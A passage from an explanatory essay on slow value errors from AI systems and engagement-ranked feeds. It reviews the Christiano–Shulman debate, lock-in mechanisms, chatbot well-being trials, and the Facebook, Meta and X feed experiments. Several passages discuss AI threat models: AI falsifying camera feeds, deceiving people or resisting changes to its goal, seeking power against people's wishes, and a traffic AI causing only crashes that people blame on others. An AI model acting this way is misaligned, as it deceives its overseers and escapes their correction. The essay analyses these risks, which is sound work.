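The argument from adaptation is strongest for systems that spread gradually and cause recognisable harm to their early users, and weakest for consumer products that reach most of the population before their effects build up. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, the institutions that are supposed to adapt may also be getting weaker.

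### Using better AI to repair the damage

Shulman made his case for repair at the end of a long exchange with Christiano in the comments under *What failure looks like*. Shulman first complained that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking its scenarios involved no armed takeover by AI. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about how things end, but he thought the important part came earlier, while people could still act. In his view, it would be far too late by the time robot armies appeared, perhaps a year or so after things went badly wrong.

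Shulman replied that the in-between scenarios looked unstable, which left either broad repair with the help of fairly aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly tries to do what people want, or a near-total loss of human control. The one exception he could imagine was a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems.

There are good reasons to take the most hopeful view seriously. An AI interviewer could cheaply ask a million users careful questions, and ask them again a year later, so companies would have less need for proxies such as time spent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the slow scenario seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, even though people could use AI to improve it. Another commenter, John Maxwell, asked why machine learning should only search for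 strategies that raise a given measure, when it could also try many measures and keep those that generalised best.

Christiano did not directly answer Shulman's final comment, but his earlier comments show where they differed. He expected success, so he thought the most realistic failures were near misses, where people solve enough of the problem to stop AI systems from killing anyone or tampering with cameras, and have AI that helps defend them against other AI. A plot to falsify a camera feed would usually pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. Christiano expected such defences to fail eventually, but quite late. He therefore allowed for a period in which AI behaves well by every test people can apply but still pursues the wrong things.

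A toy calculation shows that whether that middle ground is stable depends on how repair works. Let e be the share of what people care about that AI systems get wrong. Suppose badly aligned AI is much worse at repair, so that an error of e in one generation becomes 5e² in the next. An error of 10% then shrinks to 5% and then to about 1%, while an error of 30% grows to 45% and then to 100%. This is Shulman's picture, with a tipping point at 20%. Now suppose instead that each generation halves the error it inherits but adds five percentage points of its own, in matters that nobody can measure, so that e becomes 0.5e + 0.05. The error then settles at 10%, whether it starts at 30% or at 2%.

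The second version is closer to the problem of slow harms, because AI can only repair problems that somebody can identify. A commenter called SoerenMind made the related point that if people ask a somewhat aligned AI to solve alignment, it may aim at the wrong thing there too. The plausible way around this is for the AI to produce solutions that people can check, but if they can check them, supervising AI was relatively easy in the first place. SoerenMind also saw how Shulman could be right. If people had one system that was somewhat smarter than them and somewhat aligned, each generation could align the next, provided that alignment improved as fast as intelligence.

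Recent evidence suggests that repair may arrive later for slow harms than for other problems. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Finding out whether a feed has worsened people's friendships is also open-ended research, with no known answer to check the results against. The gap may close, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

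Another obstacle is that someone has to want to fix the harm. Better AI could show a company exactly what its feed does to users without changing the company's reasons for keeping it. Some losses would also be permanent, since users who neglected their friendships for ten years would not get that time back even if the company changed the feed's formula.

Christiano later wrote that the failure he described would become permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power against people's wishes. This narrows his disagreement with Shulman, since both then expect permanence to come mainly from AI that people can no longer overrule. His essay therefore gives less reason to expect permanent harm from a feed that doesn't try to keep itself running. If people stay stuck with such a feed, they and their institutions must be the reason.

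### Why anyone would keep following a bad measure

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. He later used it to plan his diet. He collected careful data and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer calculated. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

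*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this story as a precedent against Christiano's argument. Dantzig had a powerful new optimiser and fully intended to follow its results, but he stopped when they were absurd. Meanwhile, he and his contemporaries used the same method very successfully on problems that suited it. The post presents this as the first of three objections and treats none of them as decisive.

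Tobias Baumann raised a similar doubt in a comment on Christiano's essay. He argued that people and companies have always pursued what is easy to measure and that others have usually kept the damage within limits, and he asked why AI should make it worse. Christiano again pointed to machine learning's reliance on trial and error, but accepted that this was a feature of particular techniques and that AI in general does not have to rely on it.

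The objection is stronger because many people would gain from noticing that a measure had gone wrong, even if the company using it would not. If a product leaves its users with regrets, a rival can win them over by offering something better. Reporters, politicians and lawyers can also make their names by exposing the harm.

But Dantzig had several advantages over the users of a feed. He could see the problem by reading the menu, before eating anything. He chose the measure, suffered the consequences himself and could go back to ordinary food without losing anything. If the computer had instead planned meals for a whole country, each tasty and only slightly unhealthy, the menu would have contained no error as obvious as 500 gallons of vinegar.

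Repeated correction could even select for harms that are hard to see. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined an AI system that controls traffic lights and learns by trial and error. If nobody has told it that crashes are bad, it will cause several that are clearly its fault before it learns from public anger to cause only those that people blame on something else. Hobson was not very worried about this, because he expected early failures to make people cautious and crude tricks to be noticed long before a system found a subtle one. For example, people would soon notice a system that tried to cut reported crime by making the report form longer.

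The fullest answer to the objection is that people may notice a bad measure and keep it anyway. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives five reasons why this might happen:

- **Competition.** An organisation that gives up a flawed AI system falls behind rivals that keep it, even if all of them would be better off without it.
- **Lobbying.** People who profit from the system use their influence to block rules against it.
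- **Ambiguity.** The system's defenders can point to rising figures, because those are what it optimises. Its critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.
- **Dependency.** Important services come to rely on the system, and people lose the skills to replace it.
- **Opposition.** A capable AI system may deceive people or resist changes to its goal.

The American police system CompStat shows how this can work without AI. It tracked crime rates and police activity, and the results affected officers' pay and promotion. Clarke credits it with making cities much safer at first, but says it later led to widespread underreporting. In one year, New York's official figures showed crime down by 80%, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. The officers knew the measure was misleading, but a commander who reported honestly would have looked worse than one who underreported.

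Competition can have the same effect on whole societies. In nineteenth-century New Zealand, each Māori tribe gained by trading land to the British for guns, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the tribes collectively lost much of their influence over the country's future. Shah found this example surprisingly apt. However, Clarke chose precedents in which correction failed or came late, and listed a search for counterexamples as future work. His cases show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often they prevent or delay correction.

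Shah thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and the other three were less important. He also questioned one of Clarke's examples, in which police departments keep using biased algorithms to predict crime. A department that dropped the algorithm might end up with more crime, higher costs and officers who were biased themselves, so keeping it could be the better choice on reflection. Clarke accepted this but added that using a flawed system now can entrench it or set a precedent for later, more powerful ones.

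Shah and a commenter called Ofer also disagreed about how easily people could see what had gone wrong. Shah argued that researchers can inspect a machine-learning system more easily than a human brain. Ofer answered that it is still easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook showed somebody a post, since the editor can explain. Ofer's comparison seems more relevant to slow harms, because the person asking is usually an outsider.

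Clarke was unsure whether it helps for a problem to develop quickly, because the first warning may come too late if it develops too fast, and people may ignore the warnings if it develops too slowly. The harms discussed here develop slowly. People will probably abandon a measure when its failures are obvious and the person who sees them can act. They are much less likely to do so when the failures are hard to see and each company or official would be worse off for acting alone.

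### The health of the people and tools doing the correcting

All three arguments depend on the system not damaging whatever is supposed to correct it. Institutions can adapt only if voters, journalists and officials can still recognise a problem and agree on it. Clarke points out that misinformation can prevent this without convincing anyone, by scattering the attention of people trying to understand what is wrong. Rival companies correct a bad product only if investors and advertisers reward something other than the same flawed measure. An AI auditor whose training rewarded agreeable answers may miss what is wrong with a flattering chatbot.

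The damage would have to be widespread to prevent correction altogether, because a court can rule on a feed its judges never use, and a country with little exposure to a system can study countries with more. Partial damage would still lengthen the delays between harm and remedy.

Several kinds of evidence would count against the assumption:

- Researchers could plant errors in news stories or in a chatbot's advice and ask people to find them. If randomly assigned long-term users found fewer than non-users, and the gap widened with use, the system would be weakening its own judges.
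- People could try two feeds for a month each, one ranked by engagement and one by users' considered judgements. If most preferred the second but companies offering it kept failing, the market would not be correcting the error.
- Testers could give AI auditors examples of harmful systems. If the auditors missed flattery much more often than faults that human reviewers considered equally serious and equally visible, they would be sharing the errors they were supposed to catch.
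- Historians of regulation could time the interval between the first credible report of a harm and its remedy. If that interval failed to shrink for comparable harms as AI tools improved, the tools would not be helping where it counts.

Someone would also have to track changes in whole societies. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI, partly because pre-release tests poorly predict the risk a model will pose in use. Repeated assessments could show whether a country's ability to respond was declining as its use of AI grew. A decline alone would not prove that AI caused it, so researchers would need to compare regions or institutions that adopted AI at different times.

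## The case that many alleged harms are small, unproven or not errors

Pessimists and optimists mostly disagree about timing, whereas sceptics question the harm itself. They argue that every generation fears its new media, and that careful studies usually find small effects. They also argue that a system can change what people want without making them worse off.

### Old fears about new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared many of these children to chronic alcoholics. Those who consumed more crime dramas were more nervous and had more trouble eating and sleeping. Many parents today would be pleased if their child listened to radio plays.

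In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) uses Preston's study to introduce a pattern she traces from novels to smartphones. People start to worry about a new medium, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry and leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from scratch because no theory carries over from the last medium. Before they finish, a newer medium arrives and the worry shifts to that. In the 1950s, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped bring about restrictions on them. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games.

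Alarm follows almost any popular medium, so alarm alone is weak evidence of harm. But this history does not show that the earlier fears were false. Orben says research seldom settled them before people moved on, so nobody knows what proportion were false alarms. She does not conclude that technology is harmless, and she cites Collingridge's dilemma as a reason not to wait for complete evidence.

### Small averages and lonely users

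Future, an online magazine run by a venture capital firm, quotes *Scientific American*'s summary of Orben's research on adolescents: technology use shifts well-being by less than half a percent, nearly the same as eating potatoes. The percentage is the share of the variation in teenagers' well-being that is associated with their technology use. If the share is 0.4%, the correlation is the square root of 0.004, or about 0.06. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would then typically score about 0.06 standard deviations below average on well-being.

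That is small for one teenager, but it is three times the 0.02 SD that produced 210,000 extra cases of depression in the earlier example of 100 million users. A stronger sceptical argument is that heavy use may be a symptom of unhappiness, since unhappy people may go online for distraction or company.

The same doubt applies to chatbots. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displaced human company, but they estimate that this lowered well-being by only about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of engagement. They adjusted for earlier well-being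 and chatbot use, but they measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey. Someone whose marriage ended between the surveys might have less company, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot caused none of this.

Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and several have found little or no harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or voice, on personal or other topics. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one. In another month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*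 (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with AI ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Experiments that changed how Meta ranked its feeds during the 2020 American election also found no significant change in political polarisation.

Other results are harder for sceptics to dismiss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. The loneliness gap was 0.16 SD two weeks after the experiment, though only 442 people answered that survey. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some later wrote that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

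Participants knew how long they had to abstain and rated their own loneliness, which could have biased the result. Zhao and colleagues also found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is another warning. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had twelve advice sessions over three weeks. The effect in the title suggests that a chatbot's style can matter even over a short period. "Near zero" therefore fairly describes many results for general well-being, but it is less convincing for people's social lives.

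### How harms and benefits can cancel

An average can be zero because a system affects nobody, or because it helps some people and hurts others. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use went with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and made little or no difference for the rest. With invented figures, a feed might affect 1,000 users as follows:

| Group | People | Effect on each person | Total effect |
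|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated users who find company | 400 | +0.2 SD | +80 |
| Users who lose sleep | 200 | −0.4 SD | −80 |
| Everyone else | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| All users | 1,000 | 0 on average | 0 |

A perfect randomised trial would correctly find an average effect of zero, and adding more participants would only make that estimate more precise. The feed's effects would show up in the overall figures only as a wider spread of outcomes. If the effects were unrelated to how well people were doing beforehand, the standard deviation would rise from 1 to about 1.02. Researchers would need around 14,000 people per group to detect that increase reliably.

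Looking at subgroups separately seems the obvious remedy, but it creates a different problem. Suppose a feed affects nobody, and researchers divide 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users into twenty separate subgroups by age, sex, income and so on. Each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A subgroup difference that passes the usual significance test by chance will look large. With only 50 users and 50 non-users in each subgroup, a difference must exceed about 0.39 standard deviations to pass. A newspaper could then report a big effect on, say, teenage boys in low-income homes when there was none.

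Researchers can guard against false subgroup findings by naming the subgroup before they see the data, or by testing the finding on new people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows why the second check matters. It found that companion chatbots had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships over 21 days. In a more detailed analysis, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. That finding is plausible, but it needs its own trial because the study didn't randomly assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike.

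Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among participants who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer, while how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. A harm that builds up over years would produce the pattern with account age, but so might some other difference between early adopters and newcomers.

### Chatbots that argued people out of conspiracy theories

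Some lasting changes are good. A good teacher leaves students wanting to read books they used to find dull, and friends pick up each other's tastes and ambitions. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots can change people for the better.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and the participant rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the first study, a random 60% of participants then had a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the reasons they had given. The others talked to it about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

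Belief fell by 21% among participants who argued with the model and by 1% among the others, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. Belief dropped below the midpoint of the scale for 27.4% of the first group and 2.4% of the second. A second study found a difference of 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted participants from the first study again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not significantly weakened. It was still 12.7 points even assuming that everyone who failed to reply had returned to their original belief.

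*Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data on 2,044 believers, down from 2,190. The exact figures above may have changed, but the overall reduction is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

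Related studies suggest that the method works quite widely. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and the firmest believers changed their minds the most. In *Just the facts*, researchers tested eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. The benefits may extend beyond particular beliefs. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot asked 200 people Socratic questions designed to make them more aware that they might be wrong.

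But the same technique can spread false beliefs. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy found the chatbot more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect on belief. The researchers' instructions therefore largely determined whether the influence was beneficial.

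### Telling a bad change from a good one

A changed preference is harder to call an error than a false belief about an election, because a system that changes people's preferences may also change what they would want on reflection. A person may therefore judge the change differently before and after it happens. Formal models of preference influence have the same problem, since someone has to choose whose preferences count.

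Four signs could mark a change as bad, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases:

| Sign of a bad change | Good change it would condemn | Bad change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would have rejected it | A bigoted student loses his prejudices at university | A child raised to expect little never learns to want more |
| The later self regrets it | A woman leaves a cult and misses its certainty | A new member is grateful to the cult |
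| The process bypassed reasoning | Someone grows to love a friend's music through hearing it often | A chatbot argues carefully from invented facts |
| Someone hid the alternatives | Parents keep sweets out of sight and their child comes to like fruit | A flattering chatbot makes friends seem tiresome |

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster focused on how preferences change. He used the term "adaptive preference" for a want that people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to want something different, which can be wise. A user who stops missing old friends because a feed has left no time for them resembles the fox, but a user who thinks about it and decides to see fewer people does not.

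In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of India who lacked clean water and enough food but did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to. Their earlier contentment was poor evidence that nothing was wrong, and asking them at a still earlier time in their lives would not have helped. Nussbaum instead judges people's lives partly by a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including being healthy and having friendships. With such a standard, one can identify a loss that nobody complains about. The standard can also be paternalistic, and a critic of AI could use a carelessly written list to call any change she disliked a harm.

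L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives reason to doubt the judgment of both the earlier and the later self. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it, but a human cannot know what it is like, and the vampires' approval may simply result from having become vampires. Having a first child raises a similar problem. The earlier self lacks important information, and the experience that provides it also brings new values.

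In her essays *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann proposes asking how far a person directed a change in their own values. She also warns that AI could do harm by preventing legitimate changes in values. A feed that always catered to the tastes a user had at eighteen would be a bad influence, even though it fully respected who the user was at that age.

These standards can lead to different judgments about an ordinary case. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some of them on assigned personal topics. Before and after, they reported whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both. Emotional support from ChatGPT shifted these preferences even among participants who had not chosen it.

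A participant who would never have confided in a machine might, a month later, prefer talking to ChatGPT to talking to her sister. She would have objected to this change beforehand but doesn't regret it now, and she could have talked to her sister throughout. It is unclear whether the change bypassed her reasoning, because she may have learned what such conversations are like or merely formed a habit. If she spent a month talking to her sister again and still preferred ChatGPT, the sceptic's case would be stronger. If she had become lonelier without connecting it to the chatbot, Nussbaum would have grounds for concern whatever she said she preferred.

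The signs are more useful together than separately, and they work best when the person looking back is well informed. The people whom a chatbot persuaded of a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot highly before they knew it had misled them. Their approval would count for more if they still approved after being corrected.

### What a null result can show

The main reply to the empirical argument is that a study's failure to find an effect is weak evidence against one if the study was unlikely to detect it. Suppose someone thinks a harm of 0.05 SD is as likely as no harm. A trial with 100 people per group will find no significant effect 95% of the time if there is no harm, and about 93.5% of the time if there is, so a null result should lower the probability of harm only from 50% to 49.6%. With 6,400 people per group, the trial would miss the harm only 20% of the time, so a null result should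 lower the probability to about 17%.

Fang and colleagues had roughly 330 people in each third of their sample. Comparing two of these groups would reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 SD, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. The trial is therefore good evidence against large differences between these kinds of chatbot use over four weeks. It offers little evidence about differences of 0.05 SD, and none about the effects of ten years of use.

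This reply leaves harm possible but gives no evidence of it. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, says it is reasonable to worry that handing over mental work weakens people's abilities, but argues that knowledge of how young brains learn is not enough to establish lasting cognitive or moral damage. To establish that, researchers have to see how people manage once the AI is no longer available. Large studies that find no effect also limit how big the harm could be, and a pessimist is no longer making an empirical claim if no result would count against it.

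### Who should have to prove what

Some critics of new technology favour the precautionary principle, which Orben describes as reversing the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its product was harmless. Orben considers this extreme. It could hold back useful technology, and it often fails to account for benefits such as those of the conspiracy experiments. A company also could not prove that its product causes no small, slow harm.

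Leaving the whole burden of proof with critics gives companies a reason not to look for harm. In a later report in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that technology companies leave safety research to independent scientists who lack the money and data to do it quickly. The companies can then cite the missing evidence to argue against regulation. Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which would let researchers start testing remedies before anyone had fully proved the harm. The standard would be lower still for companies that obstructed outside research and were not open about their own safety tests.

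A simple calculation supports varying the burden with the remedy. If a measure would prevent a harm of size H that has probability p, and the measure costs C, it is worth taking when

p × H > C

If there is a 5% chance of a harm that would cost society $10 billion, a measure that fully prevents it is worth up to $500 million. A holdout group costs far less than that, so weak evidence can justify one. Banning a chatbot that millions of people find useful could cost far more, so a ban should require much stronger evidence. Estimates of the probability and size of the harm will be rough, but the company can improve them more cheaply than anyone else because it has the users and the records.

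## Whether engagement-ranked feeds have done lasting harm

Social media companies have ranked feeds by predicted engagement for well over a decade, so feeds are the longest-running test of whether people notice and correct a slow value error in time. Experiments have found that engagement ranking can show people more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would and can change their opinions. The evidence that these changes persist after the ranking stops is weaker. Researchers have not shown that ranking does lasting harm to well-being or friendships, but the main experiments lasted six months at most and mostly measured politics.

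### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced a major change to its feed. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to find that time more valuable. The company was trying to replace a poor proxy objective with a better one, which it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

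Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. According to an internal note reported by CNN Business, staff put together the first version of the new measure in just over a month. A spokeswoman replied that the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch.

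The measure gave each post points for the responses it attracted:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A post that 100 people liked would earn 100 points, while a post that provoked four people into writing long, angry comments would earn 120. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

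By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported a similar complaint from a political party in Poland, whose social media team estimated that the ranking change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents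 got the most engagement.

These accounts come from interested parties, not from a controlled experiment. BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, and a party that runs nasty campaigns has a reason to blame an algorithm. Still, publishers and parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and Facebook's data scientists concluded that the weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. A company spokesman responded that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good reason to doubt that the ranking change was their main cause, but it does not rule out an effect.

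Facebook staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019 one data scientist suggested reducing the spread of posts to people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on a part of the ranking formula that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook cut this back for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after finding in tests that the change reduced the spread of false content.

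Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook had signs of trouble about six months after launch and an internal explanation after fifteen months. It made a partial fix after a little over two years and announced a broader one after three and a half. Staff found the problem and its cause faster than the pessimistic argument implies. Most of the delay came afterwards, because the fix risked lowering the measure the company was trying to raise. The formula was also not locked in, since Facebook could change it and eventually began to.

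The documents suggest that ranking changed what publishers and politicians posted, but they do not show whether years of angrier posts changed anyone who read them.

### The Meta election experiments

The largest attempt to measure effects on readers was a series of experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the ranked feeds.

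Switching to chronological feeds greatly changed what people saw, and they spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Over three months, the chronological feeds did not significantly change users' political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party).

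A companion experiment tested the part of Facebook's ranking that had most worried its data scientists. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA 2023) reports that researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* describes a third experiment, which reduced posts from politically like-minded sources and also found no detectable change in attitudes.

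In a 2024 letter to *Science*, the computer scientist Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned the study's comparison between the chronological and ranked feeds. They pointed out that Meta's emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election had overlapped with the study, so the control group's ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual. *Science* discussed the dispute in an editorial called "Context matters in social media".

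Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the dispute is about which ranking the experiment tested. This matters most for the finding that people saw more untrustworthy content without ranking, because the emergency measures could have produced much of that difference. It also means the null results for attitudes may not apply to Meta's ranking in ordinary months.

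Even without the emergency measures, the experiment could not have tested everything the internal documents describe. As in experiments that pay people to quit, everyone else stayed on the usual system, so publishers and politicians still had the same reasons to write angry posts. Participants had also typically used ranked feeds for years, and three months without ranking might not undo the effects.

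### Switching a ranking on and switching it off

Researchers could test that last possibility on X, formerly Twitter, because its users in 2023 had a choice between a chronological feed and a ranked one, which also included posts from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov for *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). About 76% were already using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one.

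The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people switched ranking on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. X played no part in the study, so the worry about company involvement in the Meta experiments does not apply here.

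The table gives the effects in SD. Positive numbers for the political opinions mean a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Seeing investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
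| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The only statistically significant numbers in the table are the first five effects of switching ranking on. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD would turn an even split on some question into roughly 55 to 45. That is a noticeable change for seven weeks on a different feed, but it did not extend to which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

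A small sample alone does not explain the lack of change after ranking was switched off. About 3,760 people started on the ranked feed and about 1,200 on the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking off more precisely than the effect of switching it on. Their estimate for the combined attitudes implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. A full reversal of the effect of switching on would have given a result near −0.12.

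To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues examined the posts people saw. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

People then followed some of the accounts they had come across. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants, and those who had switched ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

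These choices also affect a chronological feed, because it consists of posts from followed accounts. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had started without ranking. Those who had switched ranking on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have kept seeing much of what the ranked feed had introduced them to.

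The Meta experiments may have found no effect because people who have used a ranked feed for years may already follow the accounts that influenced them, and turning off the ranking leaves those accounts in place. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook altogether reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. Deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which could explain why it reduced polarisation when switching to a chronological feed did not.

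The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who used the chronological feed at the start had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may also have been more independent or more easily influenced by unfamiliar posts. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off, but unmeasured traits could still explain it.

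They also did not switch ranking on and then off again for the same people. The claim that the new opinions persist is therefore an inference from the accounts people followed and from the null result in a different group. It may apply less to Facebook, where many connections are offline friends and relatives.

The finding may also be specific to X in the summer of 2023, and the change in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. A different ranking algorithm might have moved people to the left or not at all.

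Neither a conservative shift nor a liberal one is a harm in itself. The result is relevant to slow value errors because the participants had not chosen to be influenced this way. They chose which accounts to follow, but the ranking largely determined which new accounts they came across. It is also unclear whether anyone at the company intended the effect, since an earlier analysis found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

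Gauthier and colleagues measured people's opinions, but not whether people would still endorse the change in their opinions once they knew what had caused it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of influence and some evidence that the influence lasts, but it does not show that anyone was worse off.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

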